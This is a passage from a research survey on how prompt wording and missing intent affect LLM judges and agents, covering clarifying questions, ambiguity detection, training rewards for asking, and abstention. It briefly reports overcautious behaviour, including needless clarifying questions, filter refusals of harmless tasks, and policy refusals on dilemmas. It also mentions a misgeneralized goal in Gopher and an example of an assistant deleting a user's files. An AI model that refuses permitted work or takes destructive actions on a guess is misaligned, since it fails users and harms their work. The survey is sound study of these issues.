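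In the general one-step formula from *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), the value of a question is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now, minus a penalty for asking. An answer that can't change any belief or decision therefore adds no value. For example, asking which currency the shop uses would resolve an uncertainty about the discount function, but no answer would change the verdict. The decision rule in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also penalizes long messages. There is no penalty within a word budget, and beyond it the penalty rises steadily until the messages reach twice the budget.

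Testers can measure whether an agent asks the right questions by computing the value of each fact it could ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this, Ask2Decide, in which a person holds facts that are missing from the agent's records. A solver calculates how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if a fact stays unknown. The benchmark also includes control facts that don't change the best plan, so an agent gains nothing by asking about everything.

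All these calculations rely on the judge's own estimate of how likely each intent is. A judge that assigns a 99% probability to the intent that 65-year-olds should qualify will estimate that asking would improve accuracy by less than one point, even if the shop's discount actually starts at 66.

### Prompts that barely state the task

Many studies of prompt sensitivity used prompts that barely describe the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the sensitivity this explains. They used three small Llama models, each with and without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, sorted news into four topics and answered multiple-choice questions. For each task, the researchers wrote or collected ten minimal prompts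 with no instruction and ten that named the task and the permitted labels.

The table shows some of the results when the researchers took the most probable label as the answer. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the ten prompts, so a higher figure means greater sensitivity to the prompt.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 43.6% (14.4) | 57.0% (0.6) |
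| Llama 3.1 8B tuned, multiple choice | 51.2% (20.7) | 68.9% (0.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reviews | 69.2% (7.3) | 85.4% (4.3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reviews | 82.6% (5.1) | 77.6% (11.9) |
| Llama 2 13B, news | 60.5% (7.6) | 49.4% (3.8) |

Instructions almost eliminated the variation on multiple-choice questions. Results on other tasks were mixed, and all three untuned models were less accurate on news with instructions. Examples could replace instructions. When the researchers added two examples per label to the minimal prompts, the tuned Llama 3.1's standard deviation on multiple-choice questions fell from 20.7 to 2.4 points.

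The probabilities of the labels suggest why minimal prompts were unreliable. After a minimal prompt, untuned Llama 3.1 gave "negative" and "positive" average probabilities of 0.6% and 1.9%, compared with 23% and 30% when the prompt included instructions. The news topics got at most 0.03% each with minimal prompts. The researchers were therefore often comparing words the model was very unlikely to write. When they let it write freely after a minimal prompt, it classified only 4% of the reviews correctly, because models often continued with something else, such as more description of the film. In terms of the mixture, "classify this review" was one of several possible intents, and not the most likely one.

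Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity at each layer. For most models and tasks, the middle layers contained enough information to classify the texts well with either kind of prompt, and accuracy fell only in the last layers. This fits the idea that a missing instruction changes what a model does with a text more than how well it reads the text. But such classifiers don't show that the model would use this information.

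The study is only indirect evidence for the mixture. It compared tiny probabilities, a kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticised, so some of the variation may come from the measurement. Its minimal prompts also left out the task, whereas a prompt with the discount function and the question "Does this function have a bug?" includes the task and leaves out only the shop's policy.

### Lost information and changed words

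Programming tasks make it easier to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of changing words. Akli and colleagues added typing and formatting errors to some task descriptions, made some vaguer (for instance, by replacing "sort" with "arrange") and deleted requirements from others. On HumanEval, scores fell further when more information was removed. Errors lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points, vaguer wording by 7.1 and a deleted requirement by 11.8.

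The vaguer versions also had less informative names, such as `place_between` instead of `intersperse`. The new names account for about 3 of the 7.1 points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing when only the description changed, but 6.7 points when the names changed as well. A function's name can convey much of its intent, so replacing it with a vaguer one removes context as well as changing the wording.

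On LiveCodeBench, which has longer and more repetitive descriptions, vaguer wording lowered the success rate by only 0.2 points. This is weaker evidence for the mixture than it appears, because many gains and losses offset each other. A typical model lost 43 of the roughly 258 problems it had originally solved on LiveCodeBench, and about 20 of 120 on HumanEval, or roughly one in six on both benchmarks. It also gained 41 new successes on LiveCodeBench, but there it had nearly 800 unsolved problems, compared with 44 on HumanEval. Individual solutions were therefore no more secure with the longer descriptions, even though the average held steady. The longer descriptions may still have helped, since LiveCodeBench problems are harder and a model's solutions to them may be more fragile to begin with.

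An older study, *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024), analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. The students saw a few test cases and described the function in words, and code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model for programming, wrote the code. Experts listed the facts, or "clues", that each description needed. One student explained how to add up a grocery bill with tax but forgot to say that the total should be rounded to two decimal places. The code failed until the student added this.

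Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% when at least one was missing. Students who left out clues may also have written worse prompts in other ways, so the missing clues may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tested wording in an experiment. They made 65 substitutions of technical terms, such as "whole number" for "integer", and had two Llama 3.1 models write code from the original and altered prompts. Most effects were small or undetectable. Several of the harmful substitutions changed the meaning, such as "print" for "return" or "set" for "list", which name different things in Python.

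These results suggest that information matters more than vocabulary. They don't show that vocabulary matters more when information is missing, because the researchers didn't compare the effects of the substitutions in complete and incomplete prompts. Rewording also rarely made up for missing information. When a prompt had fewer than half the clues, adding or removing detail in the existing ones succeeded only 11% of the time.

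Factual questions can also lack the information needed to choose an answer. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a small language model to look for such questions in four benchmarks. It classified between 16% and 53% of the questions in each benchmark as underspecified, although it agreed with an expert's labels only 77% of the time on a separate test. The benchmark's answer to the question in the title is Manchester City, while GPT-4o answered Leicester City. "The Championship" is the second tier of English football, where Leicester has played and Manchester City was not playing, so GPT-4o may simply have interpreted the question differently.

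The researchers then had one model rewrite the underspecified questions and another answer the rewritten versions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, GPT-4o's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. Scores rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. In the eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the quiz questions of TriviaQA fell by 1.6 points.

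The rewriting model could see the correct answers, so it may have added hints as well as the missing context. Huang and colleagues found that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a hint can point to an answer without using its words. They describe the gains as an upper limit. The experiment shows that clarifying a question can change the answer a lot, but it didn't test whether clarified questions are less sensitive to paraphrase.

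### Ten identical answers to an unclear request

If a model chose among the possible intents at random, repeating an unclear request would reveal the ambiguity. Several tools for detecting unclear programming tasks rely on this. They have a model write several programs for the same task and treat differences in the programs' behaviour as a sign that the description needs clarifying.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, show that a model's programs often behave consistently even when the task description is defective. They used 378 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, in versions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 32B each wrote ten programs per task, at a temperature that allows variation. All ten programs gave identical outputs on the benchmark's tests for 50.3%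 to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect.

One original MBPP task, for example, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes text and numbers. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests expect the largest whole number. Both readings are reasonable, but because the programs agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the second. Richter and Papadakis use the term "detrimental collapse" for cases where all the programs agree and none is correct. This happened on 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks and on 23% to 55% of the altered ones.

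The mixture can account for this because it uses the probability that the model assigns to each intent, which can be close to 1 for an intent the user never had. Unclear descriptions did make the programs more varied on average, so disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement doesn't show that a request was clear. Ten identical programs are also weak evidence, since a model that would write a different program a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of producing ten that agree.

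Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that asks a question only when GPT-4.1-mini's programs differ, with another model answering as the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the tool raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below GPT-4.1-mini's 75.8% with the original descriptions. For 23% of these tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything. Some of its questions were irrelevant because they concerned differences between programs that were all wrong.

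A model could instead list the possible meanings of a request before it answers. The method in *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) does this by generating clarifications, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the uncertainty from the size of the groups. It might detect an intent that a model can describe but never acts on. Such cases seem to be common, since Su and Cardie's models often recognised an ambiguity when asked about it but answered the question anyway. The method can't help if the right intent isn't on the list.

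Different judges can also agree on the wrong reading. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editing model rewrote the parts of a grading guide on which five judges disagreed most. The judges then agreed more on one of three datasets, a collection of news summaries, but came no closer to the experts' ratings. The editing model worked without any human ratings, so it could make the guide more definite without bringing it closer to what the experts had meant.

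### Wording effects that remain when the purpose is clear

The strongest evidence against the mixture as a full explanation comes from Jin and Chen's code reviews. Longer prompts sharply increased GPT-4o's rejections of correct programs, even though every prompt stated the requirement. For nearly half of the rejections, the stated reason was simply that the logic was wrong, which is hard to explain as a different guess about the intent. The mixture could still explain some rejections based on rules that the requirement didn't contain, since a written requirement may leave gaps.

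Security faults are a cleaner test because hardly anyone wants a program that an attacker can take over. If the mixture account is right, wording should not affect whether models detect them. Yet when Shahriar and colleagues mentioned the drawbacks of false alarms in the prompt, models detected far fewer vulnerabilities, including kinds that are normally easy to recognise from a pattern in the code.

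Wording must therefore also affect the second factor in the formula, the chance of a report for a given program and intent. A more realistic version is

$$P(\text{report})=\sum_i P(\text{intent}_i \mid \text{wording}) \times P(\text{report} \mid \text{program, intent}_i\text{, wording})$$

The second factor now includes changes in the judge's criterion. Stating the purpose removes the uncertainty in the first factor but not these changes.

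It may not even remove that uncertainty, because a judge can disregard what the prompt states. In a test on 1,000 medical conversations reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model rewrote each grading criterion to mean the opposite. The verdict on the same reply should then have reversed every time, but it reversed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Some of the rewritten criteria may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. A judge like this would seem stable in a test that only paraphrased the criteria.

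### Varying the wording and the purpose together

An experiment testing whether a stated purpose reduces sensitivity to wording has to vary both the purpose and the wording. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did something similar for writing tasks. They collected 20 requirements each for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt contained a different combination of ten requirements for its task, so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. They then checked how often three models met each requirement.

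Models' behaviour depended much more on the rest of the prompt when a requirement was missing. After the researchers excluded requirements that conflicted with one another, the standard deviation across prompts was 7.1 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Models still often did what was wanted without being told, and in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They were better at guessing requirements about format (70.7%) than those that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

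The mixture predicts this pattern, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, and a rate so close to 100% can't vary much. The prompts also differed in which other requirements they contained, so the experiment didn't test paraphrases, and the models were writing texts instead of judging them.

None of these studies varies both the wording of the question and the stated purpose of the program that a model judges. The discount function shows what such an experiment could reveal. The table compares two explanations for the rise from 50% to 86% when the question changes to "find the bug". One is that the wording changes only the judge's guess about the policy. The other is that it changes only the judge's readiness to report, and multiplies the odds of a report by the same factor in every row.

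| Policy in the prompt | Neutral question | "Find the bug", if it changes the guess | "Find the bug", if it changes readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 50% | 86% | 86% |
| 65-year-olds qualify | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Discount starts at 66 | 5% | 5% | 24% |

The last row can distinguish the explanations because the function is correct and the prompt states the policy. Any rise in false alarms beyond what repetition produces must therefore come from something other than a guess about a missing policy. The first row can't distinguish them, and the second hardly can, because the judge already reports the fault nearly every time. GPT-4o's extra rejections in Jin and Chen's study resemble the last column, but the requirements in that study were not always as definite as the policy here. A conclusive test would need many functions like this one, where a single sentence settles whether the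 code is right.

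## When models ask for the intent

A judge that hasn't been told who qualifies for the discount can ask. To get the missing fact, it has to notice that the code doesn't settle what should happen to customers aged exactly 65, choose to ask instead of guessing, and ask a question that draws out that fact. "Should a customer who is exactly 65 get the discount?" would do this, but "Could you provide more context?" might not.

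A weakness in any of these abilities limits the result. A judge that notices a missing fact 80% of the time, asks about it in half of those cases, and asks a useful question in three quarters of those gets the fact only 30% of the time. The number of questions alone can also mislead. ChatGPT often asked for more information in 2023, but many of its requests concerned programs whose faults a better reader could find without help.

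### Noticing ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they ask about it. They used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real search queries that annotators had checked for multiple meanings. The annotators had found 575 of the questions ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses. Su and Cardie gave each question to ten models twice, once asking whether it was ambiguous and once asking for an answer.

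Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When asked for an answer, most models answered more than 95% of them, and none answered fewer than 86%. No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, and seven did so on fewer than 1%. The following table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked for clarification |
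|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Su and Cardie conclude that models know about ambiguity but don't show it. The results for clear questions weaken the claim that models know, because most models also called many of those questions ambiguous. Based on their use of the label "ambiguous", the ten models have a *d′* between 0.04 and 0.65 for telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, which is low. GPT-4o and GPT-4 have almost the same *d′* (0.55 and 0.53), although one used the label five times as often as the other on ambiguous questions. Much of the apparent recognition may therefore be a readiness to say "ambiguous" once a prompt raises the possibility. Some of the false alarms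 could also be real ambiguities that the annotators overlooked.

A model that asked for the intent behind every question it judged ambiguous would interrupt many users unnecessarily. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so on 5.4% of the clear questions and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones, so it was no more likely to ask when a question was ambiguous.

A model can also misidentify what information is missing, and a clarifying question based on that mistake wouldn't get the information. Human annotators often attributed ambiguity to missing scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. The models cited scope much less often than the annotators did, and more often attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things.

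#### The effect of adding passages

In another condition, the models also received Wikipedia passages related to each question. The passages improved their answers but made them ask for the intent even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

The passages had a similar effect on GPT-4o's labels. It called 62% of the ambiguous questions and 36% of the clear ones ambiguous, down from 80% and 62%. Its *d′* rose only from 0.55 to 0.68, while its criterion moved from −0.58 to about 0, so the passages mainly made it require more evidence before calling a question ambiguous. A passage that answers one reading of a question can easily make the question look unambiguous. Supplying the code around a function might likewise make a judge less likely to ask what the function is for, but this experiment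 didn't include code.

#### Limits of the experiment

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a prompt that asks for an answer may itself discourage questions. GPT-5 nano, which classified the replies, was also inconsistent. It found that GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions and almost never refused or asked for clarification. By that count, it should have labelled about 99% of the replies as answers and nothing else, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. Errors of this size are larger than any of the clarification rates, so the small differences between models mean little, though the general finding that models rarely asked is much more reliable.

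### How often coding agents ask

Newer models ask more often when they work as coding agents, although the rates differ widely. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 30 long programming projects. Another language model played the user, revealed the requirements gradually and commented on the results. A judge model then counted the turns in which the agent asked for information, a decision or approval and waited for the reply. It also counted the turns in which the question concerned something the project needed.

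| Model | Turns with a question | Turns with a relevant question | Tests of new features passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.6% | 16.9% | 51.5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 55.9% | 47.2% | 49.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 36.5% | 30.2% | 49.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 45.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 | 28.3% | 23.5% | 44.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 12.7% | 11.4% | 40.5% |
| Hy3 | 54.1% | 42.5% | 38.7% |
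| Qwen3.5 397B | 16.3% | 13.8% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.0% | 14.4% | 37.2% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 17.1% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 14.7% | 12.0% | 29.9% |

Seven of the 13 models asked in fewer than 20% of turns. Even these rates are far above those for the AmbigQA questions, but the two tests measure different things, because a request for approval counts as a question here and the simulated users were often vague on purpose.

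Models that asked more questions also tended to pass more tests, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Deng and colleagues think frequent questions helped Claude Opus 5 and Hy4-Preview work out what the user wanted. That is plausible, but more capable models may simply be better at both asking questions and passing tests. The correlation also has clear exceptions. Hy3 asked in more than half of its turns and passed only 38.7% of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked a third as often as Claude Opus 5 and did about as well.

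GPT-5.6 Sol also looked up later versions of the projects' code more often than any other model, which could have saved it from asking some questions. But the two models tied, at about 47.5%, on the parts of the projects that the researchers had invented, whose solutions weren't online. A capable agent can evidently make up for asking less, perhaps by reading the existing code more carefully or guessing better.

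#### Whom the agents ask

The simulated user could be a person who can't program, a product manager, a developer new to the project or an experienced software architect. The figures are averages over all 13 models.

| User | Turns with a question | Turns with a relevant question | Tests of new features passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-programmer | 29.9% | 19.9% | 23.0% |
| Product manager | 19.6% | 16.7% | 30.5% |
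| New developer | 26.4% | 23.9% | 35.6% |
| Software architect | 40.3% | 37.6% | 78.5% |

The agents asked the architect most often, and 93% of those questions were relevant, compared with 67% of the questions to the non-programmer. The architect also checked the work thoroughly and gave detailed feedback, so better questions explain only part of the difference in results.

Deng and colleagues also gave eleven of the models every requirement at the start, with no user to talk to. These models passed 60% of the tests on average, compared with 22% when they had to get the requirements from the simulated non-programmer. Their questions therefore failed to recover much of what a full description would have given them. But the comparison overstates how much the models lost by not asking, because the non-programmer sometimes confidently suggested a wrong approach and changed course later. Such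 a user also can't answer questions about the code, even relevant ones. For example, a shop owner could say whether 65-year-olds get the discount, but not whether the comparison should be `>` or `>=`.

#### Figures from real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software vendor Cosmic, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

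Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The increase is weak evidence that Claude notices missing information, because a complex task involves more decisions, and an agent that paused at random decisions would also ask more often. A task's complexity also doesn't determine whether information is missing, since a complex task can come with complete instructions and a simple one, like checking the discount function, can lack an essential fact.

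Claude stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13% of cases. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), which may also reveal a preference the user had not stated. Other stops were to gather test results (21%), get missing passwords or access (12%) or get approval (11%). People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Claude could perhaps have prevented some of these interruptions by asking, but the figure doesn't separate missing context from corrections.

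### Research agents that fill the gap themselves

An agent that writes long reports can misread a request and run many searches on the wrong subject. Wen and colleagues studied this with three such agents that search the web. To find out what people leave out of their requests, they had three junior researchers use an agent of this kind for two weeks, then compared the researchers' original requests with the final versions. The final version added something in 176 cases. The original request lacked scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%.

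The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from requests in three benchmarks. A model sorted the agents' responses by whether the agent asked for clarification, stated an assumption and continued, or showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table gives the range of results across the benchmarks for the vaguest requests.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
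|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu 8B | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in at most 1.7% of cases when only the scope was missing, even though omitting the scope made its reports significantly worse on two of the three benchmarks. It seems to have asked mainly when a request was so vague that the model could hardly start.

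One request was about using an inhaled drug, tranexamic acid, to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the reference to the operation, DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs and covered 42% of the original requirements, down from 83%. DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 cite sources in their reports, and those sources supported the claims about as often when requests were vague as when they were specific, so a reader couldn't tell from good citations that a report had answered a different question.

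When requests were vaguer, a larger share of the words in the agents' searches did not come from the user, earlier searches or documents the agents had found. These words probably reflect what the agents assumed to fill the gaps.

In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no sign of noticing the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, and requests with serious gaps are harder to answer well anyway. The score also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can see and correct it. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so it can't show how much asking would have improved the reports.

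### Why training can discourage questions

Developers often train chatbots on raters' choices between two replies to the same request, which makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reply raters prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this training discourages clarifying questions. A rater who sees only one turn compares a finished answer with a question that has not yet led to an answer, and can easily prefer the finished answer even if it guesses what the user meant.

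Their remedy is to judge the conversation one exchange later. The rater answers the model's question and sees its next reply before choosing. For example, ten shop owners might ask about the discount function, with six wanting 65-year-olds to qualify and four not. An immediate "Yes, this is a bug" is right for only six of them. If the model first asks about 65-year-olds and then gives each owner the right verdict, it is right for all ten, so asking scores higher. If all ten want 65-year-olds to qualify, both approaches satisfy everyone, and the immediate verdict scores higher so that the model doesn't learn to ask for no reason.

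Zhang and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using AmbigQA questions and simulated users who each had a particular answer in mind. In one comparison, the models always asked a question first, and only the method of ranking the questions during training differed. Ranking them based on the next exchange gave scores 4 to 6 points higher than ranking them with a reward model trained on single-turn preferences. For the Llama 2 model, the score for matching the users' intended answers rose from 28.3 to 32.8.

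This comparison shows that later turns help identify useful questions. It doesn't directly test whether single-turn raters are the reason models ask so rarely, because the reward model only compared one question with another. Some of the benefit of asking may also have come from hints. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with one clear meaning. The simulated users knew the right answer, and although the researchers removed replies that contained it, the remaining replies could still have hinted at it.

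They also trained models that could either ask or answer immediately. The Llama 2 version went from asking on 12% of requests to asking on 56%, but its choices of when to ask matched the human labels of ambiguity only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It did better at answering immediately when it already had the right answer. A model trained this way learns when a question improves its own result, which isn't quite the same as learning when a request is ambiguous.

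### Rewarding a question for what it finds out

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a newer method that gives separate rewards for asking at the right time and for asking something useful. The paper tests it mainly on questions about companies' financial tables. One question asks for the amount of an "operating loss carryforward", but the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019.

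Training starts with about 1,300 example conversations. The model then practises on new requests, making five attempts at each. In every attempt it can think, ask the user a question or give a final answer. GPT-4o plays the user and has the request's intended meaning, along with instructions to supply only the detail that the model asks for. Training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

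The basic reward is the overlap between the final answer and the correct one. A further reward measures how much the user's reply helped:

$$\text{gain}=\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{with reply})-\log P(\text{correct answer}\mid\text{without reply})$$

A fixed copy of the model supplies both probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.42. The reward is zero if the reply doesn't change the probability. The method also caps very large gains and losses so that a single reply can't dominate the training.

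In the example, the original model with a suitable prompt asked "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave the wrong figure. After CIGAsk training, the model asked "Which period are you asking about?" The user replied that they meant the end of 2019, and the model answered correctly.

The gain alone gives the model no reason to ask when none of its attempts includes a question. The last reward therefore depends on whether the request was ambiguous, according to labels in the training data:

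| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

#### What each reward contributes

Li and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,952 requests and repeated the training without one or both of the added rewards. The score measures overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Score | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests |
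|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Practice with the basic reward | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Basic reward and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Basic reward and ambiguity reward | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The ambiguity reward made the model much more likely to ask questions and better at distinguishing ambiguous requests from clear ones. Adding it to the other two rewards raised *d′* from about 0.85 to 1.78. The gain reward mainly made the questions more useful. In conversations where the model asked a question, the score was 0.768 with all three rewards and 0.700 without the gain reward.

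The ambiguity reward also improved the questions. Without it, about twice as many questions failed, often because the model also wrote the user's reply or just restated the request.

The copy that measures the gain has to stay fixed. When the researchers used the model being trained instead, the score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests. They think this happened because the measure of a good question kept changing as the model learned.

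The method also relies on users who can answer. When a model with 3 billion parameters played the user, its reply matched the intended meaning in only one of eight cases the researchers checked. The trained model then asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous requests instead of 87%. The users in all these tests were simulated, and the trained models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to real users or the largest models. Each result also comes from a single training run.

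### Asking when nothing is missing

Unsuitable examples can also teach a model to ask unnecessary questions. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes how Gopher, after seeing only sums with two unknowns, asked "What's 6?" when a sum had none. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had learned to adjust the number of questions, but not that the number could be zero. Examples with nothing missing would have shown the difference between asking for what one needs and always asking something. CIGAsk includes such examples and penalises questions about them.

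With CIGAsk, the model still asked many unnecessary questions, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. In every 100 requests, it would ask 14 needed questions and 22 unnecessary ones, so about three fifths of its questions would be unnecessary. If every question burdens the user equally, the benefit of a needed one must be about 2.6 times that burden for the questions to be worthwhile overall. A Gemma 2 model trained by the same method asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of the clear ones. About one in six of its questions would be unnecessary, and the benefit of a needed question would have to be only 1.2 times the burden. Asking fewer questions about clear requests can therefore matter more than catching a few more ambiguous ones.

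The untrained 7-billion-parameter model did worse when a prompt made it ask a question before every answer, and its score fell from 0.312 to 0.177. A prompt that let it choose whether to ask raised the score to 0.481, but the model chose badly, asking questions about 41% of the clear requests and 33% of the ambiguous ones.

Questions also have drawbacks that these scores don't include. A user has to stop and think about each one, and an agent working alone may wait a long time before anyone sees its question. Sometimes the agent could have found the answer itself. Wen and colleagues argue that agents should distinguish between uncertainty that more searching can resolve and information that only the user has. A judge can check whether a calling function rules out zero, but it can't find the shop's discount policy in the code if nobody wrote it down.

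### What developers' rules recommend

Developers' published guidance favours clarifying questions but leaves the model to decide when to ask them. OpenAI's Model Spec presents such questions as a way to avoid pursuing the wrong goal, and one of its examples is an assistant that responds to "clean up my desktop" by deleting all the files. Asking is clearly worthwhile in that case, because a wrong guess could destroy the user's work. A wrong verdict on the discount function is easier to reverse, unless an automatic system uses the verdict to change the code or block a release.

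*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline, which OpenAI allows users and developers to override. A company that runs a judge in an automatic pipeline could therefore tell it never to ask questions, since nobody would be there to answer. The judge could still state its assumption, for example in a conditional verdict.

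Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. It presents this as a safety measure as well as a convenience, because an agent that stops when it is uncertain gives people a chance to correct it before it acts, though this only works if the agent detects its uncertainty.

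## When models decline to judge

A judge can decline to give a verdict instead of asking for missing information. It may do so for three different reasons, and each calls for different context. Researchers often put all such replies in one column of a results table, headed "refused" or "no answer".

| Why the judge declines | Example | Context that would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| It has too little information about the item | Does the loan classifier really predict repayment? | Whether an applicant can appear twice in the data |
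| A safety rule applies because the asker's purpose is in doubt | Could somebody get past this login function without a password? | Who owns the system and why they are asking |
| The matter is contested | Is it fair to give older customers a discount? | The standard to apply, such as a law or the shop's own policy |

Missing information is easiest to deal with if the model identifies it. While preparing data for *VulnLLM-R* (2025), researchers found that many functions in the vulnerability dataset PrimeVul came with too little context for a reliable judgement. They prompted a model to answer yes or no on whether the context was sufficient, and to list any other functions it needed.

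Stating the purpose of a request may overcome a safety refusal, although a model usually can't check whether the statement is true. It may have no effect if a separate filter blocks the request. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models 5,314 passages from US court opinions and asked which legal holding each passage cited. The content filter of Claude Haiku 5.5's provider blocked one passage, which came from a criminal case, although the task was harmless.

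A model may also decline to judge a contested question for safety reasons, so the topic alone doesn't show why it declined. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had judge models read other models' answers to moral dilemmas, and counted non-committal answers separately from refusals. The only judges that refused on policy grounds were Claude Opus models, and they did so only on two veterinary dilemmas, while GPT models judged the same answers. Combining the two counts would have made these refusals look like reluctance to take a moral position.

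Sometimes a system reports that there was no verdict even though the model reached one. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examines 33 cases in which a fact-checking system returned "not enough information". The model judging the claims had declined in 15 of them. In the other 18, it had reached a verdict, but a rule in the surrounding software overrode it. For example, the software rejected a verdict of "supported" if the model had marked every passage of evidence as refuting the claim. In all five cases of this kind, the model's assessments of the passages pointed to the right answer. The researchers discovered the problem only because they recorded the verdict before and after the software checked it.

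### Questions without enough information

*AbstentionBench* mostly tests whether models decline when they can't know the answer. It also includes subjective questions, and it doesn't focus on safety refusals. Its more than 35,000 unanswerable questions come from 20 datasets. One question is about how much of a drug to give a dog, but it leaves out the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. Others contain a false assumption, have no known answer, or concern events after the model's training. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

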